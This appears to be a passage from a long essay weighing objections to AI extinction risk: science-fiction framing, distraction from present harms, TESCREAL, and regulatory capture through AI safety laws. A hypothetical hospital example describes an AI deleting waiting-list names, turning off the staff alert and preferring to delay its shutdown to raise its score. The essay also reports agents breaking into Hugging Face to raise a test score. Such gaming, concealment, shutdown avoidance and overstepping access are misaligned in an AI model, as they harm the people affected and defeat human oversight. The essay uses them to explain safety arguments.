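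None of this shows that people believe what they see. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or engineering, half in 2021–22 and half between October 2024 and February 2025. They asked the students to imagine a very good and a very bad future with AI, and separately asked what they expected to happen. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight said science fiction had not influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it.

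Most of the students found the bad future easier to describe, but few expected it to happen as it does in films. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. The typical student thought it contained some truth, greatly exaggerated, and put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films so negative. Fiction seems to have helped these students describe a disaster without convincing them that one was coming, which counts against the claim that films caused the fear. But the sample was small, the students were young and educated, and the interviews can't show what they would have believed if they had grown up without such films.

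Vicsek and Pinter infer from the interviews that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble films. They did not measure this, but it is plausible. If they are right, the Terminator has hurt safety advocates at least as much as it has helped them.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested the related question of whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, including on whether humans might lose control of it. Participants answered questions before and after reading passages written to resemble real public discussion of AI. Any immediate effect was modest, so this experiment also found little sign that people are easily led. But a few paragraphs are much less exposure than a lifetime of films, so the result provides little evidence about the claim that a century of fiction has conditioned people.

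### The Terminator and the waiting list

In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network becomes intelligent, decides in an instant that all people are a threat, and starts a nuclear war. It later sends a killer robot in human form back in time to murder the mother of the man who will lead the resistance. Almost all of the plot depends on the network's awakening, its hostility, the robot's human body and time travel.

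The argument that safety researchers make does not depend on science fiction. Suppose a hospital group gives a capable AI system access to its booking software and tells it to make the waiting list, which has 10,000 names, as short as possible. The system compares four plans by how long it expects the list to be under each. If staff notice that names are missing, they will restore all 10,000.

| Plan | Chance that staff restore the list | Expected length |
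|---|---|---|
| Schedule operations more efficiently | none | 8,000 |
| Make the referral form harder to fill in | none | 5,000 |
| Delete the names | 30% | 0.3 × 10,000 = 3,000 |
| Delete the names and turn off the alert that would warn staff | 5% | 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 |

The last plan scores best. The managers wanted healthier patients but asked for a shorter list. The system conceals what it has done because concealment improves its score. It has no grudge against the patients and needn't be conscious. If the managers meant to switch it off before it started, the list would stay at 10,000, the worst result by its measure, so a plan that delayed the switch-off would score better too.

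One sceptic in the 2023 survey wrote of AI, "It will only do as programed," which is what the system in this example does. Another didn't see why people couldn't just turn off a dangerous computer. People at the hospital could do so if they found out in time and the system couldn't stop them.

The example is invented and simplified. Developers usually train an AI system on many examples and on people's judgments of its answers, rather than giving it a single number to reduce, so it may well learn what the managers meant. Safety researchers worry that it will instead learn something close to what they meant, and that the difference will appear only when the system gets new powers. To cause human extinction rather than just falsify a waiting list, the system would also have to be far more capable than the people trying to stop it, have access to much more than booking software, and have a goal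 that conflicted with human survival. A sceptic can reasonably dispute any of these steps, but calling the argument science fiction doesn't address them.

### After the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to raise a test score. The break-in resembled both a film and the waiting list more than most AI news does. It did little to change the claims that AI risk resembles science fiction and that science fiction causes people to fear it. A film may still explain why someone was already afraid, but that person can now cite a real event.

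The claim that there is no evidence has weakened most. Its broadest form, that AI systems take unintended harmful actions only in stories, is now false. Several of the reasons people gave in 2023 are also weaker now. About a fifth of those who disagreed said AI was not a threat *yet*, and one wrote that it was just "taking information and rewriting it". That was a fair description of a chatbot at the time, but not of agents that can attack another company's computers. Nobody has asked the same people the same question since the break-in, so we can't tell how many have changed their minds. The Royal Society report was similarly cautious at the time, suggesting that human-like AI might be decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all.

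The break-in does not refute a narrower version of the objection. It showed that agents would cross a boundary to improve a score, but not that they could kill anyone or keep control once people tried to take it back. People who expect AI to cause a series of expensive accidents would have predicted much the same incident as people who expect extinction. The break-in is therefore strong evidence that AI will not always stay under control, but much weaker evidence for either forecast over the other.

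## The objection that extinction talk distracts from present harms

AI ethics critics argue that talk of extinction diverts limited attention, money and legislative time from people whom AI is already hurting. This could be true even if the danger of extinction is real. It is a claim about effects, so researchers can test it, and a few have.

### The critics' case

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the harms of programs that generate text. The researchers who wrote that paper, among them the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter in a reply published through DAIR (2023), the research institute that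 Gebru founded.

Critics of the letter complained that it addressed none of the harms AI companies were already causing. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The critics said that companies exploit workers and take other people's data to make products that enrich a few firms, and that synthetic text and images spread prejudice and make it harder to know what is true. They wanted people to listen to migrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering what AI systems produce, and artists whose work companies had taken.

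They also argue that people who picture a "powerful digital mind" tend to blame the machine and forget the company that built it. Such people may also trust its answers too much. On this view, exaggerating what AI can do is harmful even if it distracts nobody from present harms.

Other critics make the point about resources more directly. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said in October 2023 that treating hypothetical harms as more important "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, called the warnings a "ghost story" that diverted attention from the problem regulators needed to solve. The editors of *Nature* agreed, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an article responding to them.

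Blake Richards and three colleagues explained in the magazine *Noema* how talk of extinction might divert attention from present harms. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so public attention concentrates on a few subjects. Vivid subjects attract it more easily. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from before ChatGPT's release, one expert said that the "wonderful stories" in popular books on superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it poses the greatest risk.

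Put together, the argument needs five premises.

| Premise | What would test it |
|---|---|
| 1. Attention, money and lawmakers' time for AI are limited | Whether budgets and agendas for AI grow when a new worry appears |
| 2. Extinction talk takes a substantial share | Counts of articles, grants and hearings by subject |
| 3. That share comes out of present harms | Whether coverage, grants and bills on present harms fall below what they would have been |
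| 4. People already harmed lose protection as a result | Laws that legislators dropped, weakened or delayed for this reason |
| 5. The loss outweighs whatever the warnings prevent | The likelihood and size of both kinds of harm |

The third premise is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings. Alexander sums up the critics' charge as the claim that every inch of newspaper space given to extinction is one less for plagiarism and water use. That is true if an editor sets aside a fixed space for AI, but an editor who thinks AI is suddenly big news may expand AI coverage by dropping a story on another subject, such as football.

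Critics rarely argue for the fifth premise because most of them think extinction by AI is imaginary, which would make any attention to it a waste. Someone who accepts Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance would want some attention diverted to it. The distraction argument therefore can't establish how much attention extinction deserves without considering how likely it is.

### What five headlines did to readers

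The best evidence on individual readers comes from two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in all:

- 3,000 Americans on February 1;
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on May 21;
- 4,800 Americans on June 13.

Nobody took part twice. The participants came from Prolific, in samples balanced for ideology and gender.

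Each experiment randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines, one group about existential threats, one about immediate harms, and one about AI's benefits. The fourth read nothing. The headlines were real, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures: how capable AI was of causing each, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

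The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. The adjusted p-value is the chance of an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the number of hypotheses. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at a 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by luck alone.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
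|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
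| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm rose among people who read that AI might kill everyone, although only one of the rises is statistically reliable. The ratings should have fallen if extinction talk crowded out other concerns. If anything, these readers became slightly more willing to believe that AI also spreads bias and misinformation. This makes sense, because a reason to distrust a technology in one respect is often a reason to distrust it in others.

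The exception came in the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the third study did not reproduce it. The third study's published figures imply a range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The simple average of the two studies' estimates is a fall of 0.16 points. A small distraction effect on this one measure therefore remains possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

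In every group, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* described them as "much more worried" about present risks, but people can think a harm less likely and still fear it more. Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, which is strange because existential harm would be a catastrophe for the whole species, and suggests that many used the scale loosely.

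A more basic limit of the experiments is that premises 1 to 3 are about scarcity, while a participant using a rating scale can give everything a 9. Hoes and Gilardi also had people rank outcomes and offered them a petition on responsible AI to sign, but their article focuses on the ratings. In addition, the participants who were given headlines read five of them, once, a year after the 2023 extinction statement. Any effect of the earlier coverage would already have reached all four groups, including the one that read nothing.

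### Editors, funders and legislators

Readers' opinions don't determine what editors print or which bills get a hearing. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of effects on news coverage and legislation, and concluded that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported". Uuk has a stake in the dispute because he works for the Future of Life Institute, whose letter Gebru and Bender attacked, but the evidence is public and can be checked.

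President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, late in the year when extinction first made headlines. It dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses as well as more extreme risks, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues count the veto against the distraction argument. The veto is weaker evidence than they suppose, because a bill that fails still takes up hearings and the time of staff and lobbyists.

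The critics' best example is Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which held four round tables on risks. Three covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth combined democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. That division of labour is reasonable if those governments and bodies do deal with them.

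The Ford Foundation, a large funder of work on present harms, increased its grants after the spring of 2023. It gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 (about $330,000 a year) and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023 ($550,000 a year). Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 a year to about $443,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work of this kind. However, foundations take months to arrange grants, so some of these decisions may predate the extinction statement. Critics could also reply that funding would have grown faster without competition from talk of extinction.

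To gauge public interest, Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis of Google searches from 2022 and 2023. More searching about existential risk had no clear effect on searches for most other topics, including algorithmic bias. As searches about existential risk increased, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose and searches for copyright fell, each by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. The analysis depends on the assumption that no outside event moved both kinds of search at once, which can't be quite right. Still, copyright, which matters a good deal to artists, is the one topic where the critics' prediction came true.

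The evidence on whether extinction talk crowds out attention to present harms is thinnest for news coverage, where one would most expect it to happen. Hoes and Gilardi cite earlier research in which alarmist coverage of AI often drew on extinction themes, but we can't tell from this whether stories about bias became rarer.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who thinks extinction forecasts are too unreliable to guide policy, once accepted the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He considered individuals and the coalitions that lobby governments separately, and thought neither had been distracted. His admission carries some weight because he still rejects the warnings about extinction.

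Nearly all this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, when extinction was a much smaller story than it became in September 2026. We can't infer from a summit agenda or a few million dollars in grants what happens when a single warning reaches 100 million people overnight and the president answers it. Talk of present harms may also crowd out talk of extinction. Some safety advocates complain that Trump administration officials dislike campaigns against bias, associate the word "safety" with them, and so stop listening before anyone gets to loss of control.

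### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further than the distraction argument. They think the fear of superintelligence and the race to build it come from the same source. Torres, a former longtermist, coined an acronym for the seven movements involved and explained it in a 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

- **Transhumanism** holds that people should use technology to turn themselves into superior "posthumans", perhaps immortal ones.
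- **Extropianism** was the first organised transhumanist movement, from the late 1980s and early 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism** expects technology, perhaps driven by self-improving AI, to advance faster than people can understand.
- **Cosmism** looks forward to merging with machines, settling space and re-engineering the universe.
- **Rationalism**, **effective altruism** and **longtermism** complete the list.

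The first part of the thesis is about people, and Torres's example in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* is Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Bostrom is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement and helped found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres and Gebru found they couldn't introduce such people without listing half a dozen movements, so they coined the acronym.

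The second part of Torres's thesis is that these people share a vision of abundance, immortality and trillions of posthumans among the stars, and see superintelligence as the quickest way to get there. But a machine that could do that could also kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it probably would, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks it very unlikely and considers building AI a moral duty. Torres sees this as a disagreement about odds between people who want the same future. Sam Altman's career fits the thesis rather well. NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'* quotes a 2015 essay in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he co-founded OpenAI the same year.

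The third part is the link to eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to change the population by controlling who had children. After genetic engineering arrived in the 1970s, others hoped to redesign individuals directly. Torres connects the two through Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres also argues that the attitudes behind eugenics survive today, citing a racist email that Bostrom once sent to the Extropians' mailing list and a passage in which he listed less intellectually talented people having more children as a possible existential risk. In a joint paper, summarised in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that such prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. They say the movement therefore builds systems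 that harm marginalised groups, and that the builders talk about "safety" to escape accountability.

If they are right, the distraction is worse than it first appears, because the debate that gets most of the publicity is an argument within one group about a future few people asked for, while everyone else lives with the products. Gebru argues partly from her own experience. She recalls that ten years earlier these ideas were on the fringe of AI and she could ignore them. By 2023 their adherents were funding companies such as Anthropic, and she felt they were "preventing me from doing my job".

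### Two replies

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the concept is useful for explaining Silicon Valley to outsiders. Yudkowsky and Andreessen do share assumptions that most people would find odd, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped and Andreessen wants it to go as fast as possible, so the label can't be used to predict what either will do, any more than a senator's belief in elections can be used to predict his vote.

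The beliefs in the bundle are also easier to hold separately than Torres allows. Brennan knows effective altruists who worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. Most Americans think AI could threaten humanity, and hardly any of them can be cosmists. According to Brennan, Torres favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky wants something similar, although the two hold nearly opposite views of the future. Brennan concludes that Torres's real disagreement with the longtermists is about a question of fact, since anyone who expects AI to cause extinction within thirty years will put it ahead of climate change, whatever their philosophy.

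The argument from eugenics has the same fault as using Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud to dismiss warnings about AI, because it judges an idea by its origins. Huxley also helped found the World Wildlife Fund, and that doesn't discredit wildlife conservation. Gebru and Torres have a stronger point about the eugenic attitudes that survive. A company whose leaders rank people by intelligence may well overlook the people its products hurt. But one can test that directly by checking whether its products treat some groups worse than others, and the result won't depend on where its leaders' ideas came from.

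### Demands both camps could share

People who disagree about extinction can still want the same laws, and at least three measures would serve both camps. In 2023, Gebru, Bender and their colleagues criticized the letter but agreed with several of its recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. They also agreed that unelected technology executives shouldn't be making decisions about AI. DAIR itself demanded that companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products do.

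| Measure | Against present harms | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | A rejected job applicant can sue over a biased hiring system | A company pays when its agents break into someone's computers |
| Audits | Outsiders check whether a system treats groups unequally | Outsiders check whether a model evades its monitors |
| Transparency | Artists learn whether a company trained on their work | Governments learn what a new model can do before its release |

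Something like this has already happened. Narayanan observed that since Biden's order, the two coalitions have repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts, though they have generally been unwilling to work together.

The overlap is limited, and the critics' first premise is true in the cases it doesn't cover. An auditor who can find bias in a lending system may not know how to tell whether an AI agent is hiding something, so a regulator with a fixed budget has to choose whom to hire. Swoboda and colleagues give the similar example of removing biased material from training data, which helps with present harms but may do nothing about loss of control.

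The two sides clash more over how to describe AI than over money. A safety campaigner who wants a strict audit law will naturally stress how powerful AI is becoming, and Gebru and Bender consider such talk harmful. The campaigner and these critics could agree to demand audits much more easily than they could agree on why audits are necessary.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may narrow this gap, because it was a loss of control that harmed a real company. (Mitchell was Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist when she criticised the 2023 letter.) Both sides can use the attack to argue for liability. Safety researchers can describe it as agents escaping from their makers, and the critics can say that OpenAI ran a dangerous test behind an inadequate barrier and should pay for the damage.

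### The critics in September 2026

The new warnings did not persuade the critics. On September 11, the day before Amodei's essay, NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today’s harms* (2026) reported that she was still arguing, much as she had in 2023, that talk of extinction can hide present harms and the people responsible for them. The scientist Gary Marcus had already gone further, blaming doom talk for making those harms worse.

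In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) criticized the people who warn of extinction, calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicting that its sale of shares would bring the movement billions of dollars. This complaint is about money as well as reputation. If the money arrives and goes mainly to work on extinction, that would be a far better test of the distraction argument than the grants of 2023.

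Some critics also suspected that the companies were raising the alarm on purpose, to draw attention from nearer harms. Alexander replied in October with evidence that the fear is sincere. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers, most of whom had no company ties, 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks companies invented the worry, but it doesn't answer Buolamwini, because even sincere warnings can take up legislators' time.

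Karpf found more to agree with, sharing Amodei's worry about the commercial race. He adds that regulation can change which uses of AI make money. If he is right, the race is a common cause of bias, exploitation and recklessness with powerful models, and a regulator who could restrain it would not have to choose which of them to address.

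## The objection that safety rules serve the largest companies

A regulator can end up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. Opponents of AI safety laws say that Anthropic and OpenAI want this, and that they warn of catastrophe to get rules only large companies can afford to follow. The objection is based on a respectable economic theory, and one can check its predictions against the bills these companies have supported and opposed.

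### How an industry acquires its own rules

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. People now associate him with the idea of "regulatory capture", though he never used the phrase in the article, according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

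Stigler asked why American oil companies had sought limits on imported oil instead of cash. The limits cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, and he thought the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But every new refinery could have claimed a share of the cash. He concluded that an industry with enough political power will usually try to control who can enter it. For example, the federal board that licensed airlines had not let any new major carrier start up since the board was created in 1938.

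A rule can restrict competition even if its stated subject is something else. In the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which helps protect roads. But Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station and only 7,000 if it served two or more. A heavy truck does the same damage to the road in either case, but it competes with the railway only if it serves more than one station. Stigler compared the limits in 48 states. They were stricter where railway journeys were short, which is where trucks took the most business from trains, and looser where many farmers owned trucks. They were also looser where the roads were good, so concern for the roads played some part.

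AI safety laws could help large companies in four ways. A law could keep newcomers out directly, for example by requiring a licence to train a large model. It could also impose costs that a large company barely notices, which the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls raising rivals' costs. Large companies could gain influence because they know more than the regulator. Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, points out that governments struggle to match private salaries and so depend on people close to the technology. Finally, staff can move between companies and government, so an official who hopes for an industry job has a reason to be lenient. ProMarket (2021) includes such jobs among the rewards an organised industry can offer.

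Safety rules can come to serve the largest companies without any bribery, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes. A few companies with a lot at stake will organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. AI seems especially vulnerable to this problem, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons: the technology changes fast, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

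Stigler's theory is often too sweeping. A later article in ProMarket objects to the words "as a rule", and Stigler himself noted that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so governments tend to favour them over the largest ones when handing out benefits. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8%. Laws that exempt small AI companies follow the same pattern.

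A rule can do good and still reduce competition. The economist Sam Peltzman gives the example of American drug approval (summarised in Conversable Economist, 2022). Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large firms can afford it more easily, but few people would abolish the tests for that reason.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Some people support a law because they think it is right, and others support the same law because they profit from it. Bruce Yandle, an economist who went to work for the US government in 1976, expected businesses to welcome his efforts to get rid of costly rules, but some feared he would succeed. He explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with an example from the American South. Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported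 these laws because they removed legal competition on Sundays.

Each group needs the other, because the Baptists provide a public reason for the law and the bootleggers provide money and political help. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) adds that bootleggers care about the details. They want less competition but no drop in drinking, so they would not support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays. The details can therefore show who gains. Yandle looks for rules that require a particular technology, exempt existing firms or set stricter limits for new ones. In 1977, for example, Congress required every new coal-fired power station to install costly equipment for cleaning smoke, even if it burned clean coal. Environmental groups and the producers of dirty coal both welcomed the law.

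The model leaves open whether the Baptists are right, since drinking may do serious harm even though a bootlegger profits from the law against it. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) finds the same kind of alliance behind deregulation too, with different moral arguments. For example, someone may sincerely believe that AI safety laws will let China win, while a company backs him to avoid the expense of complying.

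### One accusation, three claims

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's model to AI. He cast people who feared catastrophe as the Baptists and AI chief executives as the bootleggers, who would profit if the government protected a few approved companies from start-ups and free software. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. He was especially worried that regulation would harm open-weight models. David Sacks made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025 and blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups.

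Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents in the space", as quoted by From the New World, a newsletter that supports his view. He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The Daily Signal reports that he criticised Europe's privacy law for the costs it imposed on small firms. In September 2026, according to The Dossier, he compared the companies' new campaign for regulation to a "Trojan horse".

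Put together, their argument has four steps:

1. Safety rules have costs that do not shrink much for a smaller company.
2. Large companies can therefore afford them more easily than their rivals can.
3. Large companies ask for the rules because of this advantage.
4. They talk about catastrophe to win public support for the rules.

The first two steps are about how a rule works, and the last two are about motives. People who make the accusation may mean any of three things, each of which requires different evidence.

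| Claim | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| The fear is fake | Executives who privately dismiss the danger, or staff who know that they do |
| The fear is sincere, but the rule helps large companies | The costs and exemptions in the rule itself |
| The fear sells the product | Customers or investors who pay more because of the warnings |

Two or all three of these could be true at once of different people. Someone could also sincerely fear AI and notice that the fear is good for business.

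The people making this accusation also have interests at stake. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, and Meta was giving its models away when LeCun made the accusation. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) questions the sincerity of companies that complain of regulatory capture when the complaint serves their interests, and cites both men. Those interests are a reason to check the accusation, but they don't make it wrong.

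### What the companies asked for

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which is evidence against the claim that large AI companies want safety laws to keep out competitors. The 2024 bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and required their developers to have safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut a model down. OpenAI said the federal government should handle this kind of regulation. Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, supported the bill.

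Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill, wanting the state to focus on punishing companies after a disaster and to drop a proposed new agency. After legislators weakened the bill, Dario Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway, complaining that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He was objecting that the bill spared small developers, whereas Andreessen said such rules would crush them.

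SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires less. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked California to accept companies' compliance with European or federal arrangements instead.

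Critics can cite Anthropic's own reasons for supporting SB 53. The company said the bill would legally require practices that it and other leading developers already followed. In early 2024, a former congressional staffer had suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies may use this as a tactic, seeking laws that require what they already do so that they spend nothing extra while competitors have to catch up. Still, a legislator who wanted to stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones would write much the same law.

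SB 53 seems to give the largest companies little advantage by Yandle's test. It sets lighter duties for small developers and doesn't exempt companies already in the market. It also lets developers write their own safety plans, so they don't have to use a method that a competitor owns.

The industry has lobbied more consistently against state AI laws than for them. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules. That June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

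The White House tried again with a legislative framework in March 2026. A speaker on a podcast transcribed by Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) described it as three pages of "very broad preemption of state AI laws" (federal law overriding state law) with very little federal policy. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said it lacked "significant substance" (*Warner Statement on the White House’s AI Legislative Framework*, 2026).

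Companies that wanted costly rules as a barrier to entry would have little reason to fight for their removal. The industry's efforts to remove such rules are therefore evidence against the accusation for the industry as a whole, but the accusation could still be true of Anthropic, which has repeatedly opposed those efforts.

### A rule that costs $5 million

Suppose that complying with a safety law costs any company $5 million a year, and that the law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as the main duties in SB 53 do. Illinois's SB 315 also has a revenue threshold. The last column of the table covers the case in which ten states pass such laws and a company has to do the work separately for each.

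| Yearly revenue | Cost of one law, as a share of revenue | Cost of ten laws |
|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 0.008% | 0.08% |
| Just over $500 million | 1% | 10% |
| Just under $500 million | nothing | nothing |

As a share of revenue, the cost is 130 times as high for the smaller covered company as for the larger one. Andreessen and Sacks are right that a fixed cost favours the biggest companies, but the rivals it hurts most already earn half a billion dollars a year. A start-up below the threshold pays nothing, so the rule gives it a small advantage over both covered companies.

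A single law probably wouldn't change which companies win. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars. $5 million is half of one per cent of that sum. Most companies that cannot afford to comply could not have afforded to build a leading model either.

Growing past the threshold does bring a sudden cost. A company that keeps ten cents of each extra dollar it earns would need another $50 million in revenue to cover it. A few firms might delay growing or split up to stay under the threshold, which is why SB 53 counts affiliated companies' revenue together. A law that phased in its duties would avoid most of this problem.

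Complying with ten separate state laws would cost a company just over the threshold a tenth of its revenue, while large companies could still easily afford it. This is a good argument for a single national standard, but a poor one for overriding state laws without replacing them. The actual cost would also be lower than the table shows, because a company could reuse most of one state's safety plan in the next.

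The $5 million figure is invented, and a stricter law would cost more. At $100 million a year, the smaller company would pay 20% of its revenue and the larger one about 0.15%. This difference could soon matter in California, where Newsom's office announced next steps towards "mandatory safety standards and oversight" in a press release from November 18, 2026, listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Whoever drafts those standards could protect smaller companies by making the cost rise with revenue.

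Exempting small companies also weakens the protection a law provides. A revenue threshold would exempt a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but has nothing yet to sell, although its models could be as dangerous as any other company's. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would cover that laboratory but might also cover a struggling competitor. Legislators can combine the two thresholds, as California did, by placing a few duties on every developer of a powerful model and more on those with high revenue.

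LeCun's worry about open models would apply even if compliance cost nothing. A developer cannot switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a law that held the developer responsible for every copy might stop it from releasing the model at all. That could help companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leading models run on their own systems, and harm the start-ups that build on free ones. It would also have harmed Meta, then one of the world's largest companies. Such a rule can favour some large companies over others, and a revenue threshold would not prevent that.

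### Weak rules are capture too

In public arguments about AI, "capture" nearly always means that large companies want too much regulation. Researchers use the word more broadly. For Wei and colleagues, capture occurs only when industry influence brings about a policy that goes against the public interest. Persuading legislators to abandon a good law may therefore count as capture, but lobbying for one does not.

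Researchers interviewed 17 experts from government, universities and campaign groups in January and February 2024. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and most did not think companies had captured American AI policy yet. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said that companies influenced which problems policymakers paid attention to. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and similar activity. The researchers also found that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

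The interviews are now out of date in two respects. One expert thought companies were not yet trying to use regulation against competitors, because their products were not yet a commercial success. That reason no longer holds, now that Anthropic is planning a stock-market listing at a reported $2 trillion. None of the experts thought companies were trying to change which level of government made the rules, although Wei and colleagues had listed a weak federal policy that overrides state laws as an example of capture. A year later, several of the largest companies were lobbying for something close to that.

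Seventeen people is also a small sample, and the researchers left out anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Those employees might have described the companies' motives more accurately, or more favorably.

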